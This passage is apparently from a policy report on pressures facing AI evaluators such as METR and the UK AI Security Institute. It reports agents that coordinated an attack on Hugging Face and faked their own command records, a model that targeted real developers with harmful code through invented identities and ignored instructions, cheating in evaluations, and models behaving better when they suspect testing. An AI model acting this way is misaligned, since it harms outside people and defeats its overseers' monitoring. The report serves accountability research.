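| A contract the company cannot end because of a finding | *p* falls from 20% to 5% | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Access to several companies, so that each matters less | *V* falls from $2 million to $1 million | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| A second evaluator who sees the same evidence | *q* rises from 5% to 10% | $400,000 | $500,000 |
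| A professional body that expels evaluators it catches | *C* rises from $5 million to $10 million | $400,000 | $500,000 |

Each safeguard is enough on its own here because the two sides started close together, but they may be much further apart in practice. Heavy redaction lowers *q*, since outsiders can't catch a softened conclusion if they can't see the evidence behind it. If the chance of discovery is 1%, a $10 million penalty has an expected cost of only $100,000.

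Deeper access makes *V* larger. An evaluator that has six desks inside a company and writes reports nobody else can write has more to lose than one that tests a public product. If the access is worth $6 million, the gain from softening in the example triples to $1.2 million. Evaluators have mostly asked for better access, but as access improves, both they and the companies need stronger protections.

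### Two reports in which METR described the pressure

METR has twice told readers that its relationships with companies affected a report. The first such report was the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR examined whether the agents had the means and motive to do this, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

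METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. One result was the silent exit, which let a company withdraw without the public learning it had taken part. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

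Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but if METR was less strict with weak claims that flattered the companies, the report would favor them even though every sentence in it was true. Avoiding comparisons between companies also has a drawback, because a company that monitors its agents well gets no credit and a careless one feels no pressure from its rivals. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, so it would need the companies' cooperation again.

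The second report was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the test would score them than for the answers.

The investigators agreed the scope with OpenAI on 29 July, the day they arrived. They would answer seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had published the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation.

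According to METR, the work grew from two days on site to six because the investigators kept finding that their data was incomplete. OpenAI first gave them about 80 selected transcripts. When they asked for more, it added about 200, along with the full record of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up their questions.

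On the second visit, the investigators took random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to an agent in their files. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the files held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search like the one they had proposed.

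The team learned only on its third visit that agents had successfully faked some records of their own commands, in roughly 7% of the transcripts. A report published after the second visit would have missed this.

The investigators had no power to demand data, but they could tell readers what was missing. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of the work, and an independent report full of warnings about missing evidence would have done little to restore trust in the company. OpenAI deserves credit for filling the gaps. The case also suggests that evaluators should first negotiate the right to describe the limits of their work, which gives them some leverage once the work has begun.

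METR disclosed that it had worried about giving developers a reason not to call in outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that this concern affected its "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

This motive is easier to defend than self-interest, because the public may end up knowing less if one harsh report persuades several companies to investigate their next incidents in private. But readers still get a gentler report than they otherwise would, and can't tell how much gentler. Under the formula, conscientious evaluators who count the public's benefit from future investigations as part of *V* may feel more pressure to soften a finding than cynical evaluators would.

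METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in the six days. An evaluator that had to pay for that access might not have been able to do the work, which gives evaluators another reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

OpenAI worked with METR again in November, though on narrower terms than METR had wanted, which suggests that *p* was fairly low in this case. But the industry was watching, and dropping METR would have looked like an admission of guilt. A smaller evaluator whose findings never reached the newspapers might be easier to drop.

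### Resident examiners in banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic compared METR's embedded team to resident bank examiners, who have a major advantage over METR because the law gives their agencies the right to be inside the bank. A bank can't end the arrangement after a bad report, so *p* is close to zero. If fear of losing access were the only source of pressure, resident examiners would have little reason to go easy on a bank.

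In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim described a culture in which staff deferred to banks and hesitated to contradict their own superiors. One employee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. This can happen without bribery if examiners spend every day with a bank's staff and gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable.

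In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs, after about seven months. Segarra said that managers at the Fed had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that the dismissal was related to the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit in 2014. The alleged pressure came from the examiner's own employer. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if the managers who negotiate access also decide how strongly its researchers can word their conclusions.

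The prospect of a job at the company can also put pressure on evaluators. The lead federal examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington joined the bank in 2002. Senate investigators later found that this examiner had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering. In 2004 Congress barred senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of leading its examination. No such law covers AI evaluators.

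Regulators also rotate their staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant and generally limits them to seven years at one site. The best evidence that new inspectors notice more comes from restaurant inspections. The economists Ginger Jin and Jungmin Lee studied inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010 and found that an inspector new to a restaurant reported about 13% to 18% more violations than one making a second visit. Part of the gap came from differences in strictness between inspectors, and part from seeing the restaurant for the first time.

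Federal and state regulators take turns examining many American banks that hold state charters, which allows a similar comparison. In 2014 Sumit Agarwal and three other economists reported that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. The state agencies seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the economists found no support for the idea that examiners were trying to get jobs at the banks. Alternating between agencies revealed this difference, which rotating people within one agency would probably have hidden.

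Rotating on-site inspectors does not help when leniency comes from higher up. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had considered ordering the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run into February. The commission's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to limit the cost to the plant's owner.

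METR could rotate its team at Anthropic too. Seven years would be far too long at an AI company, where methods change within months, but replacing everyone each year would waste most of what the team had learned. If METR replaced two of its six people every year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and each newcomer would have colleagues who knew the systems. METR could also ask someone who never works at Anthropic or negotiates with it to review the wording of the main conclusions.

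### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators that annoy a company may lose a project, and employees who talk to them may lose their jobs. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation, that Balesni had also worked on it, and that Wang was a programme manager.

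The fullest account of what led to this is a Wall Street Journal investigation, carried in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's staff had disagreed over the summer about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. Balesni was campaigning for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. Ryan Greenblatt, later one of the Hugging Face investigators, had drafted a similar proposal.

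On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their chats with an outside safety researcher on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

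OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings. Korbak wrote that the company had given only a spoken explanation, about "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni thought OpenAI was hinting at a leak of intellectual property and denied it, saying that the company had authorised the conversations with Greenblatt and that the proposal they discussed contained no company secrets. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, and that Wang had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. All three denied sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denied passing such information to reporters.

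OpenAI said that it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company referred to a breach beyond what the researchers had described but did not identify it. The company generally keeps employment matters private. It told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem. In its comments to Forlini, OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR.

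The available evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages on an unapproved app would make any company's investigation harder, though Korbak called them a basic security practice. But the public cannot check an unspecified breach of trust. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI never gave even them its reasons in writing, which it could have done privately without embarrassing anyone. It's also possible that the researchers broke a rule about communication channels and that OpenAI enforced it more harshly because it disliked how close they were to outside critics.

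OpenAI's history made people less inclined to take its word. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024). Aschenbrenner says the company used the allegation as a pretext after he took security concerns to its board (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. These complaints explain why many outsiders believed the three researchers, but they are not evidence of what happened in 2026.

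Whatever OpenAI's motive, an employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question sees that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR is gone, and that nobody has explained which conversation was the problem. Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". An evaluator would probably never notice this fear, because a frightened employee can answer briefly and volunteer nothing.

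In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, stay open to the wider safety community, and keep its promise to embed outside assessors. They also wanted it to set out how staff may work with outside organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said it agreed on embedding assessors and preserving monitoring. Its November agreements with METR and three other groups eased the researchers' worry that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end that work.

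The November agreements also set some rules, including pre-approved lists of employees and attestation of what they say. These rules limit contact more than they protect it. An employee on the list knows that the conversation is allowed, but not what will happen if OpenAI later decides that an answer revealed too much. OpenAI could promise in writing not to punish anyone for a good-faith answer to an embedded evaluator, outside a few named subjects such as customer data. Anthropic came closest to this when it encouraged its staff to treat METR's team as colleagues, but that doesn't protect an employee whom the company later decides to dismiss.

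### What whistleblower law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI, has protected some employees who report dangers at AI companies. The protection has three conditions, and each matters for people who talk to evaluators.

Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules protect someone depends first on their job. The rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures somebody. Korbak and Balesni probably had jobs of this kind, and Wang may have. An engineer who builds the training software and notices something alarming might not qualify. METR's staff at Anthropic would not qualify either, because they are not Anthropic's employees.

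The second condition concerns what the employee reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other requirements. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A warning that a monitoring system misses half of the agents' cheating might not meet this test, even though evaluators need that kind of information.

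The third condition creates the largest gap. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. It doesn't mention private evaluators. An employee who tells a manager about a dangerous flaw may be protected, but one who tells METR probably isn't, even if the company has invited METR to work in its offices.

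California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report violations of the law, but it protects reports to a similar list of recipients. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers, so it might cover an embedded evaluator's staff. But it too mainly protects reports to the organisation itself or to public authorities.

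If one of OpenAI's former researchers sued under SB 53, the strongest claim would therefore concern warnings made inside the company. Korbak had spent months raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor models, and Balesni said he had discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. The researcher would have to convince a court that these warnings described a danger the law covers, and then show that they contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A breach of its information policy could be such a reason, whether or not OpenAI has made it public, but the company would have to produce evidence of it in court.

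SB 53 also requires the larger developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. That helps someone who trusts the company to investigate itself. California could extend the law's protection to outside evaluators whom a company has already given access under a confidentiality agreement. Companies would object that this would legalise leaks, but these evaluators have already promised to keep the company's secrets, and they often work on its computers.

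### Lawsuits, account bans and safe harbours

Many outsiders test AI products through ordinary accounts, without an agreement with the company. The company can close those accounts or sue for breach of its terms of service. In the winter of 2023–24, the artist Reid Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce scenes and characters from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen's account, then banned the new one Southen opened to continue the work.

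Social media companies have had similar disputes with outside researchers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a tool that volunteers had installed in their browsers, saying the tool collected other users' data without permission. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hateful posts, over how it had gathered its data. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". The nonprofit still had to pay for its defence, and that expense could be enough to discourage a small evaluator. The prospect of a lawsuit, like the prospect of losing access, therefore gives evaluators a reason to soften their findings.

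Software security has partly solved this problem. Many companies publish rules for reporting flaws and promise not to sue people who follow them. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), speakers called for similar protections, or "safe harbours", for AI. Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, said one barrier auditors face is the lack of protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that existing protections cover security testing but do not clearly cover tests for bias, discrimination or harmful output. A person who breaks into a chatbot to read its secret instructions might therefore have a better legal defence than one who prompts it thousands of times to see whether it treats applicants differently by race.

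Earlier that year, a group led by the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre had proposed that companies give researchers a legal and a technical protection. A company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws. It would also protect researchers from losing their accounts for the same work, since a promise not to sue does little to help a researcher who has lost access. The group suggested that a company could let outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, and that researchers should be able to appeal suspensions, so that the company alone would not decide which of its critics were acting in good faith.

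Geiger also said that real examples of researchers giving up their work out of fear would help to persuade lawmakers. Such examples are hard to collect, because people who abandon a project for legal reasons seldom announce it. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from the copyright rule.

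The main objection to safe harbours is that they leave a gap in liability. Suppose an outside evaluator, rather than OpenAI, had run the test in the summer of 2026, and its agents had then broken into Hugging Face. A promise from OpenAI not to sue would not have stopped Hugging Face from suing the evaluator. If the law had protected the evaluator from every claim, Hugging Face would have had to pay for an attack it had no part in, unless it could recover the money from OpenAI. Full immunity would also give evaluators less reason to isolate dangerous tests properly.

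A narrower safe harbour would avoid much of this problem by protecting evaluators only from claims by the company whose model they test. Outsiders could still sue for any harm they suffered. Evaluators would then need insurance, which may be expensive or hard to find for tests of the most dangerous abilities. When a company switches off a model's safeguards for a test, it could agree in its contract with the evaluator to share the cost of any harm to outsiders. This would give the company a financial reason to check the evaluator's precautions, but also to prefer evaluators who run less ambitious tests.

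## Government evaluators

A company can put less pressure on a government evaluator than on a nonprofit one, because it does not pay the staff and has good reasons not to sue a ministry. But government evaluators answer to politicians, who may want AI companies to invest in their country, may buy the companies' products, and may want other governments to see them as leaders in AI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its budget is about £66 million a year, according to reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) said its researchers work away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Government funding does avoid the financial conflicts, but ministers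 have their own uses for AISI's results. In April 2026, after AISI showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many other countries were "extremely interested" in working with Britain, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. When the department renamed the center in June 2025, it also told the center to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The center might therefore hesitate to publish a finding that a European regulator could use against an American company.

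The main scientific advantage of a government evaluator is its access to classified knowledge. A nonprofit that asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon can't easily tell whether the answer would work, while a government can ask an expert who knows. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. But a finding based on classified knowledge is even harder for the public to check than one based on a company's trade secrets.

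### Access by agreement

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements and cannot force a company to hand over a model. The European Commission gained powers of that kind in August 2026. UK AISI's long-standing partners are Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that AISI has described the access it gets from developers as deep. For example, AISI can test models with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

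The official summaries of these agreements are short. In August 2024 the American institute announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI under which it would receive major new models before and after release and give the companies safety feedback. The announcement contained nothing about who could approve or redact a report. Outsiders therefore know less about these two public bodies' publication terms than about those of Apollo Research or Transluce.

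A minister could delay or stop an AISI report, because AISI's staff are civil servants in the minister's department. Security officials can also insist on secrecy for anything based on classified information, and British departments hold back most announcements before a general election. But AISI is in some ways easier to question than a nonprofit. Freedom of information law covers its department, with exemptions for commercial interests and national security, and its director has to answer to Parliament.

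AISI does publish results that its partners probably did not welcome. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, but did not start sabotaging safety research on its own. In July 2026 it wrote that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyberattack abilities. These reports are good evidence that companies do not control everything AISI publishes, but they don't show how many others it has withheld. Each year, AISI could list the models it tested and state how many of those tests it had not reported.

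### How Washington cut off a British evaluator

In June 2026 the US government took two steps that affected foreign evaluators. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order that planned a voluntary preview of the most advanced models for the US government before any other partner saw them. The threshold for which models counted was classified. Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everybody, according to a University of Surrey press release. Britain asked for an exemption, and Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The controls ended on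 1 July.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organization outside the United States had the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

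Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model from an American company, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

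The official's reason makes sense for a short delay, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous until defenders have had time to prepare. But AISI also wanted the model to help defenders prepare, by learning what attackers could do with it, and every week of delay left British defenders further behind. The White House had made a request, not an order, but OpenAI had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. In June, an export rule had forced Anthropic to turn off two of its models.

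On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. The Telegraph had reported the change the day before, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan attributed the change to conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

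Public funding did not protect AISI's access. AISI lost access because of a decision in another country, and nobody has reported that its findings played a part. It regained access because a minister lobbied for it, and a minister who has just won a favor from Washington may not want AISI to embarrass an American company.

AISI's reports so far show little sign of such caution. On 28 September, while the block was in force, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. On 23 October, eleven days after Narayan's announcement, it published a severe assessment of an Anthropic model. Both projects were probably well under way before the politics changed, so the reports AISI begins now will be better evidence of whether it has become more cautious.

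Some policy analysts had expected AISI to lose access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank, wrote that any UK strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped AISI much against a White House request. A guarantee from Washington might have protected its access, though a later administration could break it.

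### The accident of July 2026

Government evaluators can also cause harm themselves. In late July 2026, UK AISI was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges, in which an AI agent has to find protected data in a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the test, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

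The conduct began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI published its report on 4 August, and it was frank about its own mistakes:

- It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
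- In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.
- It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

AISI also had a recent warning. It published its finding about widespread cheating in cyber tests on 21 July, four days before the trouble started.

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behavior. The two teams had shared and discussed their findings, but their analyses were separate. Kumari described them as a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, which was inaccurate. A few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones.

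In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken its targets for part of the exercise. They added facts showing that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person to the summary of past work that the agent relied on, then let it continue in a simulation. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would do harm and was out of scope. With 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

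| Question | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How often did Mythos 5 attack in replays? | Every time, even with 16 facts showing that the target was real | In 83% of replays from one point, against 0–13% for three other models |
| Why did newer models behave better? | Perhaps partly because they suspected a test | Better training |
| Would monitoring have caught it? | AISI had no live monitoring, and the model's false excuses could mislead a monitor | Its own systems would have flagged the conduct at once |

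The two accounts agree on the main point, that Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in blaming the test, and its report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), notes that AISI had enabled internet access. But the company also wrote that the failures "speak to wider issues with the model's conduct in evaluation settings", an awkward admission to publish shortly before a stock market listing.

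Anthropic and the evaluators disagree about why the newer models behave better, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) noted. Each explanation suits the side that offers it. Better training reflects well on Anthropic, while a model that behaves only when it suspects a test makes skilled evaluators more necessary. Järviniemi and colleagues at least had a specific reason for their explanation, since Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

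The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported Anthropic's statement about its own monitors, which is hard to check because the conduct did not happen on Anthropic's systems. In four earlier incidents in its own tests, Anthropic found that a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the open internet when it was supposed to be in a simulation. The company judged that one of its monitors would probably have missed the conduct in one of those incidents.

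AISI investigated the model's conduct more thoroughly than its own. Järviniemi and colleagues limited their October report to the model's alignment, and their replays changed what the agent knew about its target, not how AISI had set up the task. The results show that Mythos 5 ignored good evidence, but they don't show how many of the 19 actions a properly designed test would have prevented. AISI addressed its own failures in the August report and in a 1 October post about tighter security. It has promised stricter internet controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, and it is reviewing past evaluations for similar conduct.

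Those are the right repairs, but the public still knows little about who approved the open internet access and when anyone last reviewed it. AISI and Anthropic also share an interest in not asking whether they should have agreed to switch off the safeguards on a model that neither understood well enough.

An outsider could ask that question. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which is more than most companies have done after an accident. But METR is not an ideal choice, because AISI is among its funders and Anthropic gives it desks and access. METR should disclose both ties in the review. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, has neither tie and can demand a department's records, though it would need technical help to read the transcripts.

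### Bias toward the government itself

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argue that some problems will not interest a government evaluator. They focus on hidden objectives that someone has trained into a model. Such a model might slant its answers toward an ideology, misbehave when given a secret trigger, or have a "secret loyalty", favoring one person or group whenever it can.

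American agencies have good reasons to test AI models for loyalty to a foreign state or to the company that built them, but much less reason to test for loyalty to the president, because every body that currently tests frontier models for the US government is in the executive branch. Officials, soldiers and congressional staff use a handful of these models to draft memos and summarize evidence, so a slight slant in one could affect many decisions.

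The executive branch could also obtain such a slant through its power to award contracts, control export licences for chips and bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that officials may never need to ask, since a company might bias its model in advance if it thought this would speed up approval.

They offer no example of a model with a secret loyalty to an American official, so their argument is about incentives. CAISI's published work fits it. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models used for comparison. The evaluation was useful, but few people would expect CAISI to publish a similar count of claims favored by the White House.

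Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team with a legal right to test the models that government uses. This would help most when Congress and the president disagree, since a Congress run by the president's party might be no more curious than the agencies. Until Congress acts, they want independent researchers to audit the commercial models, which many officials use anyway. Such audits would be limited, because in an experiment that Dillingham and colleagues cite, auditors who could only question a model failed to find its hidden goal, while those with its weights and training data succeeded.

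A foreign institute such as AISI has the expertise and no reason to protect an American president. But it can access the models only while Washington allows it, and it would risk quickly losing that permission if it tested them for bias toward the White House.

### When the state is a customer

A government that buys AI has a reason to want honest tests, since it will suffer if the product fails. But it may also want things that a safety evaluator would not. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, one of the four, later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

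In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to a November analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

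The dispute has spread beyond one contract. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, and some experts see it as a response to the case, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

CAISI would be a natural body to answer the technical question of whether a developer could secretly change how its model behaves for a military customer. But CAISI and the Pentagon both report to the president. A finding that the risk was small would undercut the government in court, and Anthropic's supporters would not believe a finding that it was large. There is no public evidence that anyone has pressured CAISI over the case, but its findings on Anthropic would be hard to trust either way while the case continues.

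Britain has a milder version of the same conflict. In February 2025, on the day it gave AISI its current name, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The government has since used frontier models in two pilots that found more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its systems. A department that relies on a product may be slower to publicize the product's faults, so AISI's reports should mention any large contract between the government and the developer.

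### What the institutes tell evaluators to disclose

AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ten members set up in 2024 under a different name. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

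*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests of ability that a computer can grade. Under the guidance, evaluators should state in their reports why they ran the test, and define exactly what they measured and what they left out. They should record what each benchmark is meant to measure and how well it does so. If they adjust their prompts or scoring, they should document every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

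A record of the attempts is the most useful of these for judging independence, because it shows whether an evaluator gave up early or tried 50 prompts and reported the best result.

In a separate post, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of dangerous details. Evaluators would withhold effective ways of getting around a model's safeguards and test questions about weapons or cyberattacks, partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep the questions out of training data. The French institute adds that evaluators should be clear about the limitations of their work.

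These reasons for secrecy are much narrower than those in most company contracts, and they don't include embarrassment to a company or a minister. The Canadian post has no legal force, but an evaluator could cite it when a company asks for a broader redaction.

The network's guidance leaves out the tests that matter most in this field, including tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Its three parts deal with scope, choosing tests and running them, so an evaluator could follow all of it without disclosing who paid, who chose the model version or who approved the text. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents. It could start by asking its members to publish their agreements with AI companies.

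## Standards, accreditation and law

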